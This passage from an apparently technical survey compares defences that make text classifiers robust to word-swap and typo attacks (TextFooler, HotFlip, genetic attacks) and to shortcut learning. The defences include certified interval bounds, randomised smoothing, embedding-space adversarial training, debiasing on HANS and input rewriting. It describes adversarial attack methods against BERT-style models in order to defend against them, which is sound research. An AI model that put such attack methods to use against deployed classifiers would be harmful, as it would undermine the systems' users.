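Jia and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 IMDb reviews with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly combines the most damaging ones. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% after normal training, 35.2% after training on random substitutions and 75.0% after training with interval bounds. The recovered share was 0.34 for random substitutions and 0.83 for interval bounds. The network trained with interval bounds had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

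Clean accuracy was 89% for the normal network and 81% for the certified one. If a is the share of reviews that attackers alter, overall accuracy in percent is 89 − 81.1a for the normal network and 81 − 6a for the certified one. The two are equal at a ≈ 0.11, so the certified network is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about one review in nine.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to a few changes per text. With this limit, they could check every variant of the short reviews in SST, at most 5,136 per review for three synonym swaps and 1,436,026 for three keyboard typos. They could then compare the true worst case with the result of HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its edits. Accuracies are in per cent, and the recovered shares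 use the exhaustive check.

| Up to three changes | Training | Clean | HotFlip attack | Every variant checked | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | – |
| | Random alterations | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 0.12 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 0.32 |
| | Interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.45 |
| Keyboard typos | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | – |
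| | Random alterations | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 0.05 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 0.22 |
| | Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0.90 |

The typo rows are the best argument for certificates. The adversarially trained network looked robust at 74.9% accuracy, but it had been trained against HotFlip. The exhaustive check found errors that HotFlip had missed, such as on "you've sern them a million times", and accuracy fell to 25.8%.

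The case for interval bounds is weaker for synonym swaps. They beat adversarial training by 1.9 points in the worst case but lost 3.3 points on clean text. Three swaps in a short review do limited damage even without a defence. Their advantage over adversarial training was much larger in Jia and colleagues' test, where the attacker could change every word of a long review.

Interval bounds work for two families of shift, but Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each. The word-level network had a guarantee against synonym swaps, and the character-level network had one against typos. These results show that the training method is general, but not that either network's robustness transfers to the other's shift.

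All these networks are small, and depth is a serious obstacle. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, because the interval grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### A vote over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so its depth doesn't matter. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied it to synonyms:

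1. Give every word x a set Pₓ of related words, by default the 100 nearest among words connected to it by a chain of synonyms.
2. Replace each word of the input with a random member of its set, and classify the result.
3. Repeat this many times and output the label with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker replaces "beautiful" with "gorgeous". The two words have similar sets, so the random sentences drawn before and after the attack are mostly the same, and the vote can't change much. Let qₓ be the smallest overlap between the set of x and the set of any of its permitted synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker may change every word, the vote share of any label can move by at most

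q = 1 − ∏ qₓ,

where the product runs over all words in the text. Let g(y) be the vote share of the correct label and g(b) that of its closest rival. In the worst case, y loses q and b gains q, so the prediction has a certificate if

g(y) − g(b) − 2q > 0.

Suppose a review has four words with an overlap of 0.95 each, and its other words have no synonyms. Then q = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185, and the correct label must lead by more than 2q ≈ 0.37, so a vote of 75% to 25% is enough. With ten such words, q ≈ 0.401 and the required lead is 0.803, so a vote of 90% to 10% falls just short. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, Ye and colleagues use a statistical test with a small, chosen probability of error, such as 1%.

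On IMDb, the smoothed BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35%. An ordinary BERT had a clean accuracy of 91%, which fell to 20.1% under TextFooler. For a convolutional network on IMDb, smoothing certified 81.16% of reviews and the method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74%. On a dataset of Amazon texts, the two methods certified only 24.92% and 14.00%, so they cannot always certify a useful share of texts.

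The size of the sets involves a trade-off, because larger sets overlap more but also contain words that are hardly related. The convolutional network's clean accuracy was 88.47% with 20 words per set, 88.09% with 100 and 67.54% with 1,000, while its certified accuracy was 65.58%, 81.16% and 65.13%, respectively. In the study of causal intervention, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% in exchange for some robustness, a loss the study attributes to the unrelated words in the sets.

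Certified accuracies from different studies are hard to compare, because each study defines its own synonym list. The method of Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDb reviews in their own test and 79.74% in the test by Ye and colleagues.

### Certificates for other word edits

Synonym swaps keep the number and order of words. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to three more edits by adding a different kind of random noise for each:

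| Edit | Random noise |
|---|---|
| Synonym swap | Staircase-shaped noise that favours close synonyms over distant ones |
| Reordering | Random changes of word order |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on the word vectors |
| Deletion | Setting the vectors of randomly chosen words to zero |

The standard result for Gaussian noise shows how such a guarantee works. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under it, the prediction can't change as long as the total change to the vectors is smaller than

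R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. More noise widens the guarantee but makes the texts harder to classify, which lowers p₁.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% in tests with five attacks on news, Amazon and IMDb texts. They also find that the certificate for insertion can cover the other three kinds of word edit. They leave out misspellings because they say spell checkers can easily detect and correct them, but the results on spelling correctors in an earlier section are less encouraging.

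Certificates for insertion and deletion prove that the prediction stays the same, even if the edit changes the correct label. Deleting "not" from "not a triumph" reverses the judgement, so a classifier that gives both versions the same label is wrong about one of them.

### Training on disturbed word vectors

A cheaper approach gives up the proof. Adversarial training in embedding space disturbs the word vectors instead of the words:

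min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(v(xᵢ) + δ, yᵢ; θ) ]

Here v(xᵢ) is the sequence of word vectors for text xᵢ, and δ is a disturbance of size at most ε. Vectors are continuous, so gradients show which direction raises the loss, and a few small steps in that direction replace the slow search over words. FreeLB, a 2020 method by Zhu and colleagues, also uses the gradients from every step to update the model, so little of the search's computation is wasted. FreeLB++ takes more search steps and moves farther from the original vectors.

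The training does not certify robustness, because gradient steps may miss the worst disturbance and the region they search may not contain the synonyms. Suppose "gorgeous" lies at a distance of 0.5 from "beautiful". If ε applies to the whole text, five such swaps have a combined distance of √(5 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, so training with ε = 0.6 covers one swap but not five. Most points in the region also do not correspond to any word.

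FreeLB++ comes from *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues that compared defences against word substitution under the same attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) also compares defences, including FreeLB and FreeLB++. The table shows part of that comparison, with BERT's accuracy on IMDb in per cent. PGD-K also perturbs word vectors, and the last row is Bouri and Saoud's own defence.

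| Defence | Clean | Under TextFooler | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | – |
| PGD-K | 93.2 | 26.0 | 0.19 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.0 | 0.23 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 0.43 |
| SAFER | 93.5 | 9.5 | −0.01 |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | 84.4 | 0.91 |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 92.1 | 90.6 | 0.98 |

The three methods that perturb word vectors recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the accuracy lost to synonym swaps, and they slightly raised clean accuracy. Interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by eight points in Jia and colleagues' test. A developer who expects few attackers might well prefer the word-vector methods.

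### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud's method limits the classifier's sensitivity directly. A growth bound matrix M contains, for each input coordinate j and output i, a number that the slope of the output never exceeds:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x.

If the input changes by δ, output i can change by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. For example, if the entries of M for two coordinates are 0.5 and 2, and the coordinates change by 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes. Bouri and Saoud derive M for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and S4, a newer design for long sequences.

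They tested the method on 1,000 texts per dataset with attacks that take synonyms from different sources. PWWS uses WordNet, the genetic attack uses word vectors, and PSO uses HowNet, a database that breaks words into units of meaning. The figures below are the convolutional network's accuracies on IMDb, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
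| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |

The new method matched interval bounds under attack without losing clean accuracy, and it trained a recurrent network more than 11 times as fast. It was less successful on S4, where its accuracy was 42.6% to 52.6% under three attacks.

But the study's claim to a certificate doesn't hold up. Bouri and Saoud cite a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDb, about 16.7 points above interval bounds. In their results, 84.3% is a recurrent network's accuracy under the PSO attack, exactly 16.7 points above the 67.6% for interval bounds. Accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so it can't serve as a certified accuracy, which is a lower bound. The PWWS attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%, so its accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the two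 is at most 76.8%.

The BERT figure of 90.6% under TextFooler also needs scrutiny. Bouri and Saoud derive no matrix for BERT itself. They freeze BERT's parameters and feed its output vectors to a smaller network, so the bound apparently doesn't limit how far a swap moves those vectors. They also suggest that low sensitivity makes it hard for attacks to find effective edits. That is good if such edits don't exist, but the search may instead be missing edits that do exist because it has lost the signal that guides it. The temperature-scaling check described earlier could reveal this.

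Bouri and Saoud did not test the method on typos, new topics or unusual words. They say it suits swaps that keep the length of the text, and they leave insertions and deletions to future work.

### When a true certificate does not apply

Suppose someone types "beuatiful" in the invented three-word example. The model cuts it into fragments whose contributions add up to −0.5. The sum is now −0.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the label flips to negative. The certificate is still true, but it does not cover this input because "beuatiful" is not on the list of synonyms.

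The developer could add this typo to the permitted changes. The range for the first word then runs from −0.5 to 2.0 and the lowest sum becomes −0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −1.0, so the prediction is no longer certified. Jia and colleagues note that interval bounds can in principle handle typos, but that typos produce more variants per word. Each added variant widens the range that the bounds must cover, which makes it harder for training to keep them narrow.

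The SAFER row in Bouri and Saoud's comparison may be a real case of the same problem. With SAFER, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDb reviews for BERT, which guarantees at least that accuracy against any swaps within their synonym list. In the comparison, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 9.5%, slightly below the undefended model's. Likely explanations are that the attack used words from outside the list or that the comparison tested a different version of SAFER, such as one without the full vote. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume a known synonym list, which attackers don't have to follow. Ye and colleagues left attacks that use other words to future work.

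A certificate covers only the set of changes stated in its proof, so a classifier's vulnerability to typos is not a fault in the proof. Certified accuracy is more trustworthy than accuracy under attack because a certificate holds against every attack within that set, including those not yet invented, whereas a tested attack may be too weak, as HotFlip was. But a certificate is poor evidence that robustness transfers to changes outside the set. A developer who reads "certified robust" as a general property of the classifier will expect protection that the proof does not provide.

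Training against a fixed set of word swaps assumes that none of them changes the correct label. Gupta and colleagues found that TextFooler's swaps often do, and lists of near neighbours can contain similar mistakes. Jia and colleagues used a language model to remove implausible substitutes at test time, but trained against the unfiltered list. Any swap in that list that changes the correct label trains the network to ignore a difference that matters.

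### Does disturbing word vectors help beyond synonyms?

Embedding-space training doesn't use a fixed list of synonyms, so it might protect against more than synonym swaps. It probably doesn't help much with typos that break a word into several tokens, because the perturbation δ has the same number of vectors as the clean text. When "nature" becomes "natuee", BERT receives three tokens instead of one, and no δ can turn the shorter sequence into the longer one. Typos that produce another whole word, such as "weak" for "week", keep the length the same, but the vectors of two unrelated words may be too far apart for a small ε. A larger ε would reach them, but it would also reach the vectors of words with the opposite meaning.

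Some indirect benefit is still possible, because a classifier whose output changes less abruptly with its input may cope better with unfamiliar input in general. The gain of about one point in clean accuracy is consistent with this, as is the transfer from word noise to character noise in Tao and colleagues' language models.

There is little direct evidence on whether these defences transfer to other shifts. The comparison above covers one dataset and one word-swapping attack, and the certified methods were tested on the edits they were built for. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* that most defences either target one type of attack or need to know the attack in advance. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add in *TextShield* that a classifier trained on adversarial examples remains vulnerable to unknown attacks,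 and propose detecting and correcting swapped words instead. A useful experiment would test a model trained with FreeLB++ and an undefended version of the same model on misspellings, slang and a new topic as well as TextFooler, and report the recovered share for each.

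## Training that discourages shortcuts

A classifier can also fail on text with no misspellings, rare words or synonym swaps, because it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicted the label in the training data but no longer does. Defences against shortcuts try to make the misleading cue less useful during training. Much of the research concerns natural language inference, in which a classifier labels the relationship between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label "entailment" means that the premise implies the hypothesis.

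### Word overlap and the HANS test

A classifier that outputs "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will correctly label "The judge was paid by the actor" as entailing "The actor paid the judge". It will give the same label when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong because in that sentence the judge paid the actor.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that ordinary training rewards this rule. In the inference dataset MNLI, 2,158 training pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, and a model can handle those with another shortcut.

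The HANS test set is designed to expose models that predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. Its 30,000 pairs, generated from sentence templates, all have this overlap, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of them. A model that always outputs "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, all did well on ordinary MNLI test pairs and on the half of HANS where the rule works. On the other half, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but did about equally well on both halves.

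BERT performs well on separate grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the model's abilities.

### Discounting what the shortcut can predict

If a developer knows the shortcut, they can build a model that uses nothing else and train the main model on what is left. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, did this for word overlap. Their "bias-only" model is a simple linear classifier that receives a few measures of overlap and no sentences. They freeze it and combine its probabilities b with the main model's probabilities p:

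p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This combination is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training minimises the loss of p̂ but adjusts only the main model, which is then used alone on new text.

Suppose two sentences overlap completely. The bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9, and the untrained main model gives it 0.5. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.45 and 0.05, which normalise to 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is −log of the correct label's combined probability, and training pushes that label's logit up with a strength of 1 minus this probability.

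| Correct label | Loss, ordinary training | Push, ordinary training | Loss, product of experts | Push, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| No entailment | 0.69 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

Suppose nine out of ten sentence pairs with high word overlap are entailments. Each entailment pushes the main model with a strength of 0.1, and the one exception pushes it the opposite way with a strength of 0.9. These pushes cancel out (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9), so nothing drives the main model to link overlap with either label. In ordinary training, the nine entailments together push nine times as hard as the exception, and the model learns the shortcut.

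A simpler method, example reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label. The weights here would be 0.1 and 0.9. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy in Clark and colleagues' test. The recovered shares are calculated from these figures, with MNLI accuracy as the ceiling.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | Recovered share |
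|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | – |
| Example reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 0.31 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 0.25 |
| Product with learned trust in the shortcut | 84.3 | 64.0 | 0.07 |
| Same, with a penalty for ignoring the shortcut | 84.0 | 66.2 | 0.17 |

The gains are modest given that always answering "entailment" scores 50%, and Clark and colleagues saw large differences between training runs. The ceiling is approximate because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three.

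The fourth row addresses a weakness of the product. The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding an artificial token to the text that pointed to the right label most of the time, and another token that showed when it could not be trusted. When it could not, the main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction in advance. It gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give one of three labels 33%. The remedy is to let the model set a weight g(x) ≥ 0 for each text:

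p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

The model can still learn the shortcut by setting g to zero, so the method in the last row adds a penalty to discourage this. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using test set results, so the scores in that row are optimistic.

Reweighting has a different weakness. In another artificial dataset, the token almost never matched the correct label, so it ruled out one label without identifying the right one. The bias-only model then gave nearly every correct label a probability of about 0.5, so the weights were almost uniform. Reweighting recovered 0.21 of the lost accuracy and the product of experts recovered 0.85, relative to a model trained with an uninformative token.

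Other methods hide the shortcut words from the model. *DBR* (2025) masks these words and aligns the model's output distributions. The masking is similar to that of medical terms in an earlier section.

### When nobody knows the shortcut

All these methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tried to remove that requirement. They added a code for a label to 30% of the MNLI pairs, and the code matched the true label in most of them. BERT learned this shortcut before it learned the task. Early in training, it classified nearly all test pairs correctly when the code was correct, and nearly all wrongly when the code was wrong.

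They use this tendency to build the bias-only model. They train a copy of the main model on a small random sample for several passes, long enough for it to become overconfident, and then use it to label the rest of the training data. If the copy gives an example's correct label a high probability, the example probably contains a shortcut, so it gets less weight in the main model's training.

They tested this on HANS, on a fact-checking set in which a claim's wording no longer predicts its label, and on PAWS, which includes sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but are not paraphrases. The results below are percentages for BERT with product-of-experts training.

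| Bias-only model | HANS, accuracy | Fact-checking, accuracy | PAWS, F1 on non-paraphrases | Ordinary question pairs, F1 on duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 63.1 | 17.6 | 87.9 |
| Built for the known shortcut | 67.9 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 84.3 |
| Copy trained on a small sample | 68.5 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 77.4 |
| Same, with the discount fading during training | 66.8 | 65.8 | 59.8 | 80.7 |

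The automatic method matches the hand-built one on all three challenge sets, but on two of them both recover only a small share of the accuracy lost relative to the task's ordinary test set: 0.23 to 0.30 on HANS and 0.10 to 0.14 on fact-checking. The last column shows how much accuracy the methods lose on ordinary data. The automatic method uses a copy of the model to find easy examples, then discounts them in training. Many of these examples are easy to classify without a shortcut, so discounting them removes useful training signal. Gradually removing the discount restores about a third of the 10.5 points lost on ordinary duplicates, but reduces the gain on PAWS.

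Shortcuts can also be found after training. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews as shortcuts and traced how language models used them. Certain attention heads, the components that determine how much one token draws on another, focused on the names and steered the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduces the effect of the shortcut without retraining.

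### Does removing one shortcut help with another?

On HANS, Clark and colleagues tested their defence against the shortcut it was built for. Their question-answering experiments suggest that a defence works better when its bias-only model closely matches the shortcut in the test. The test adds misleading sentences that contain many of the question's words but never its pronouns or numbers. Training with a bias-only model that compared all words raised F1 from 42.5 to 48.3, while training with one that excluded pronouns and numbers raised it to 51.8.

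McCoy and colleagues tested transfer between variants of one shortcut. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, most models did very well on HANS, possibly because they had memorised its templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the added data. BERT still handled left-out pairs that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on left-out passive sentences where the premise does imply the hypothesis. The added data contained many passives without entailment, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut that linked passives to non-entailment.

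The added pairs also helped greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones in a separate test with comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". That test involves the same word-overlap shortcut, but with different grammar and vocabulary.

*UNMASK* (2026) provides a harder test of transfer. It trains inference models with several shortcut defences, then uses the models to classify film reviews and news topics without further training. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "This review is positive", and the model picks the one it scores as most strongly implied by the text. With one base model, accuracy on SST-2 reviews was 81.2% after ordinary training and between 80.8% and 83.2% after six kinds of defence. Most differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

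The exception was Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model once, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. On news topics, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.0 points and lowered BERT's by 12.6. Because its effect reversed between base models, JTT cannot be called a transferable defence. *UNMASK* suggests that removing shortcuts specific to inference also disrupts surface patterns that happen to help on other tasks.

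### When the label depends on where a text comes from

A classifier may also use a text's source as a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals supply clinical notes for a classifier that detects mentions of drug abuse. Hospital A selected notes from high-risk patients, so 80% mention drug abuse, compared with 20% at hospital B. A classifier can reach 80% accuracy just by recognising each hospital's abbreviations. If the proportions later reverse, its accuracy falls to 20%.

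Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this provenance shift. If Z is the source and Y the label, it means that P(Y | Z) differs between training and use. A robust classifier f would give a note the same label if the other hospital had written it, but nobody has that second version. They therefore aim for a weaker condition, which such a classifier must satisfy:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

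Among notes with the same correct label Y, the classifier's output should not depend on the source. Conditioning on Y is essential because, in the example, even a perfect classifier outputs "drug abuse" more often for hospital A. A method that makes outputs independent of the source across all notes would therefore penalise correct answers.

Tan and colleagues' toolkit selects texts to create a shift of a chosen size. In the main experiments, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, and the test data reversed this ratio. They fine-tuned BERT, tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method, and repeated the best setting with five random seeds. Two datasets contain clinical notes, with the label "drug abuse" or "death in hospital". A third mixes generated hate speech with posts from a white supremacist forum. They also used datasets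 where an attribute takes the place of the source, such as whether an inference pair comes from fiction or whether an online comment mentions Black people.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, which here appears to mean accuracy on whichever source or group the classifier handles worse.

| Training | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Inference, by genre | Toxic comments |
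|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 37 | 51 | 36 | 51 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 63 | 72 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 56 | 67 |
| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 64 | 67 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 85 | 35 | 58 | 60 | 58 |
| JTT | 87 | 38 | 49 | 34 | 52 |
| GroupDRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 35 | 52 |
| Conditional domain-adversarial | 87 | 37 | 45 | 33 | 50 |

The methods that performed well all balance the data in some way. Downsampling discards texts until every combination of source and label is equally common. With the training proportions above, it keeps only 40% of the texts, yet it was the best or joint best method in four of the five columns. Upsampling repeats the rare combinations instead. LISA blends pairs of examples, such as two with the same label from different sources. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

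GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(x, y; θ) | group g]

It was no better than ordinary training here. One reason may be that the toolkit's formula treats each source as a group. A classifier that uses the source as a shortcut is right about 80% of the time in both sources, so neither stands out as the worst. Defining groups by both source and label would reveal the problem.

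Conditional domain-adversarial training is designed to enforce f(X) ⊥ Z | Y directly. It also did no better than ordinary training on average, which is consistent with the weak effect of domain-adversarial training on medical articles.

Filtering training data does not always work this well. Li and colleagues describe work that used a simple classifier to find and remove examples with superficial patterns. They report large drops in performance on ordinary test data and sometimes on shifted data too. Downsampling may do better because it removes texts to break one recorded correlation and leaves easy texts in place.

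This success depends on knowing the source of every training text. The tests also cover only two sources and two labels at a time. With hundreds of sources, some combinations of source and label would have so few texts that balancing would leave almost nothing to train on. Balancing by source also doesn't stop a classifier from relying on word overlap or any other unrecorded shortcut.

For developers who cannot balance their data, Tan and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on mixtures with different proportions. The size of the shift predicted accuracy after it, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97 on the three source datasets, but accuracy on ordinary test data did not. Much of this follows arithmetically from the change in proportions. For example, if a classifier gets 95% of hospital A's positive notes right but only 50% of its negative notes, its accuracy on that hospital's notes falls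 from 86% to 59% when the share of positive notes falls from 80% to 20%.

### Edited examples with changed labels

Counterfactual augmentation is another way to break a shortcut. Someone edits a training text just enough to change its correct label, and the developer trains on both versions. "A triumph, relentless and beautiful" might become "A failure, relentless and ugly". "Relentless" now occurs once with each label and no longer predicts either. The pairs are built like contrast sets but are used for training instead of testing.

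Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers edit IMDb reviews and inference pairs to change their labels while altering as little else as possible. Classifiers trained on the originals did badly on the edited texts, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both, and seemed to generalise better to reviews from other sources.

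Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, which compared the edited inference data with ordinary data of similar size. The edited data gave no advantage on new datasets and sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets. Because editing takes labour, an equal number of new examples is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget.

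*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He (2022), offers an explanation. People edit only some of the features that determine the label. If a review says "beautiful" and "I watched it twice", and the editor replaces only "beautiful" with "ugly", the augmented data link "I watched it twice" equally to both labels, so the model learns to ignore real evidence of praise. Editors may also make the same kind of edit repeatedly. If they usually create a contradiction by inserting "not", the new data strengthen the existing link between negation and contradiction.

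This explanation is consistent with both results. A few opinion words often decide the sentiment of a review, so small edits cover much of what matters. One sentence can contradict another in many more ways, and a narrow set of edits misses most of them. Edited examples should therefore help more on new data when the edits are more varied, and a developer can check how varied they are before paying for more. They can't be expected to remove every unknown shortcut, because editors can only vary what they think of changing.

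### Does adversarial training strengthen shortcuts?

Earlier research, mostly on images, found that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) argue in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that it can either increase or reduce this reliance. They support this with a theoretical analysis and experiments with linear classifiers on artificial numerical data, and did not test text.

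Each example has a core feature that always matches the label and a shortcut feature that usually does. In a simplified version, the core feature is centred on 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, while the shortcut is centred on 1 and −1. An attack that moves every feature by 0.5 towards the opposite label shifts the centres to ±1.5 for the core feature and ±0.5 for the shortcut. The core feature loses a quarter of its signal and the shortcut loses half, so a classifier trained on the altered data relies more on the core feature. If the shortcut starts out as the clearer feature, the same attack makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut.

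The full analysis supports this for attacks that limit the change to each feature separately. Training against these attacks also reduced reliance on shortcuts when the correlation between shortcut and label was only moderate. When the correlation was strong and the shortcut was the clearer feature, adversarial training made the classifier worse on balanced test data. Training against attacks that limit only the total size of the change did not reliably help.

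That pattern is a reason for caution with text, since results on HANS suggest that models pick up word overlap much more easily than grammatical structure. Synonym swaps are also poorly suited to correcting this shortcut. Replacing "paid" with "remunerated" in one sentence of an entailment pair reduces the overlap and keeps the label, which can teach a model that entailment doesn't require shared words. But the errors on HANS come from pairs that share all their words without entailment, and swapping synonyms in MNLI's training pairs would produce few of those.

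## Rewriting or flagging suspicious inputs

Most of the training methods above require access to the classifier's parameters, which developers often lack when they use a classifier through an online service. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and put a second model in front of it to rewrite incoming text or flag text that looks altered. DISP, the detector and estimator described with the spelling correctors, is an early example. Newer methods aim to handle a wider range of alterations.

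### A rewriter trained on one attack

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) built ATINTER, a T5 model with 220 million parameters that rewrites a text into a cleaned copy for the unchanged classifier.

The training data come from a single attack, TextFooler, which replaces one word at a time until the label flips. For example, TextFooler turns "The child is at the beach" into "The youngster is at the shore". If it replaces "child" first, the rewriter trains on three pairs:

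| Input | Target output |
|---|---|
| The youngster is at the beach | The child is at the beach |
| The youngster is at the shore | The child is at the beach |
| The child is at the beach | The child is at the beach |

The first pair contains an intermediate edit. Gupta and colleagues include such edits because every step of the attack lowers the probability of the correct label and is therefore worth undoing. The last pair teaches the rewriter to copy ordinary text unchanged.

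They trained one rewriter for each of four datasets: SST-2 and MR (film reviews), MNLI (inference pairs) and AG News (news items). They then ran the five attacks used in *Whispers of Doubt*, with no limit on queries. Of the five, only DeepWordBug and TextBugger edit letters.

The table gives BERT's clean accuracy and the percentage of attacks that failed, without and with ATINTER. The recovered shares come from converting the failure rates into accuracies.

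| | Clean accuracy | TextFooler (seen) | PWWS | BAE | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 4.8 → 24.0 | 13.4 → 22.9 | 33.9 → 34.2 | 31.3 → 40.5 | 18.6 → 25.3 |
| Recovered share | – | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MR | 84.2 → 84.3 | 10.7 → 21.1 | 18.7 → 26.4 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 37.3 → 45.7 | 22.3 → 32.5 |
| Recovered share | – | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
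| MNLI | 83.5 → 83.0 | 1.1 → 16.1 | 2.4 → 10.9 | 19.3 → 20.4 | 4.2 → 9.7 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| Recovered share | – | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| AG News | 94.9 → 94.7 | 18.2 → 73.0 | 43.2 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 87.3 | 47.7 → 63.9 | 38.9 → 49.7 |
| Recovered share | – | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most half a point. The defence also transferred to letter edits, which the rewriter had not been trained on. On MR, it recovered as large a share of the accuracy lost to letter edits as of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. But outside AG News these shares were small, so most attacks on film reviews and inference pairs still succeeded.

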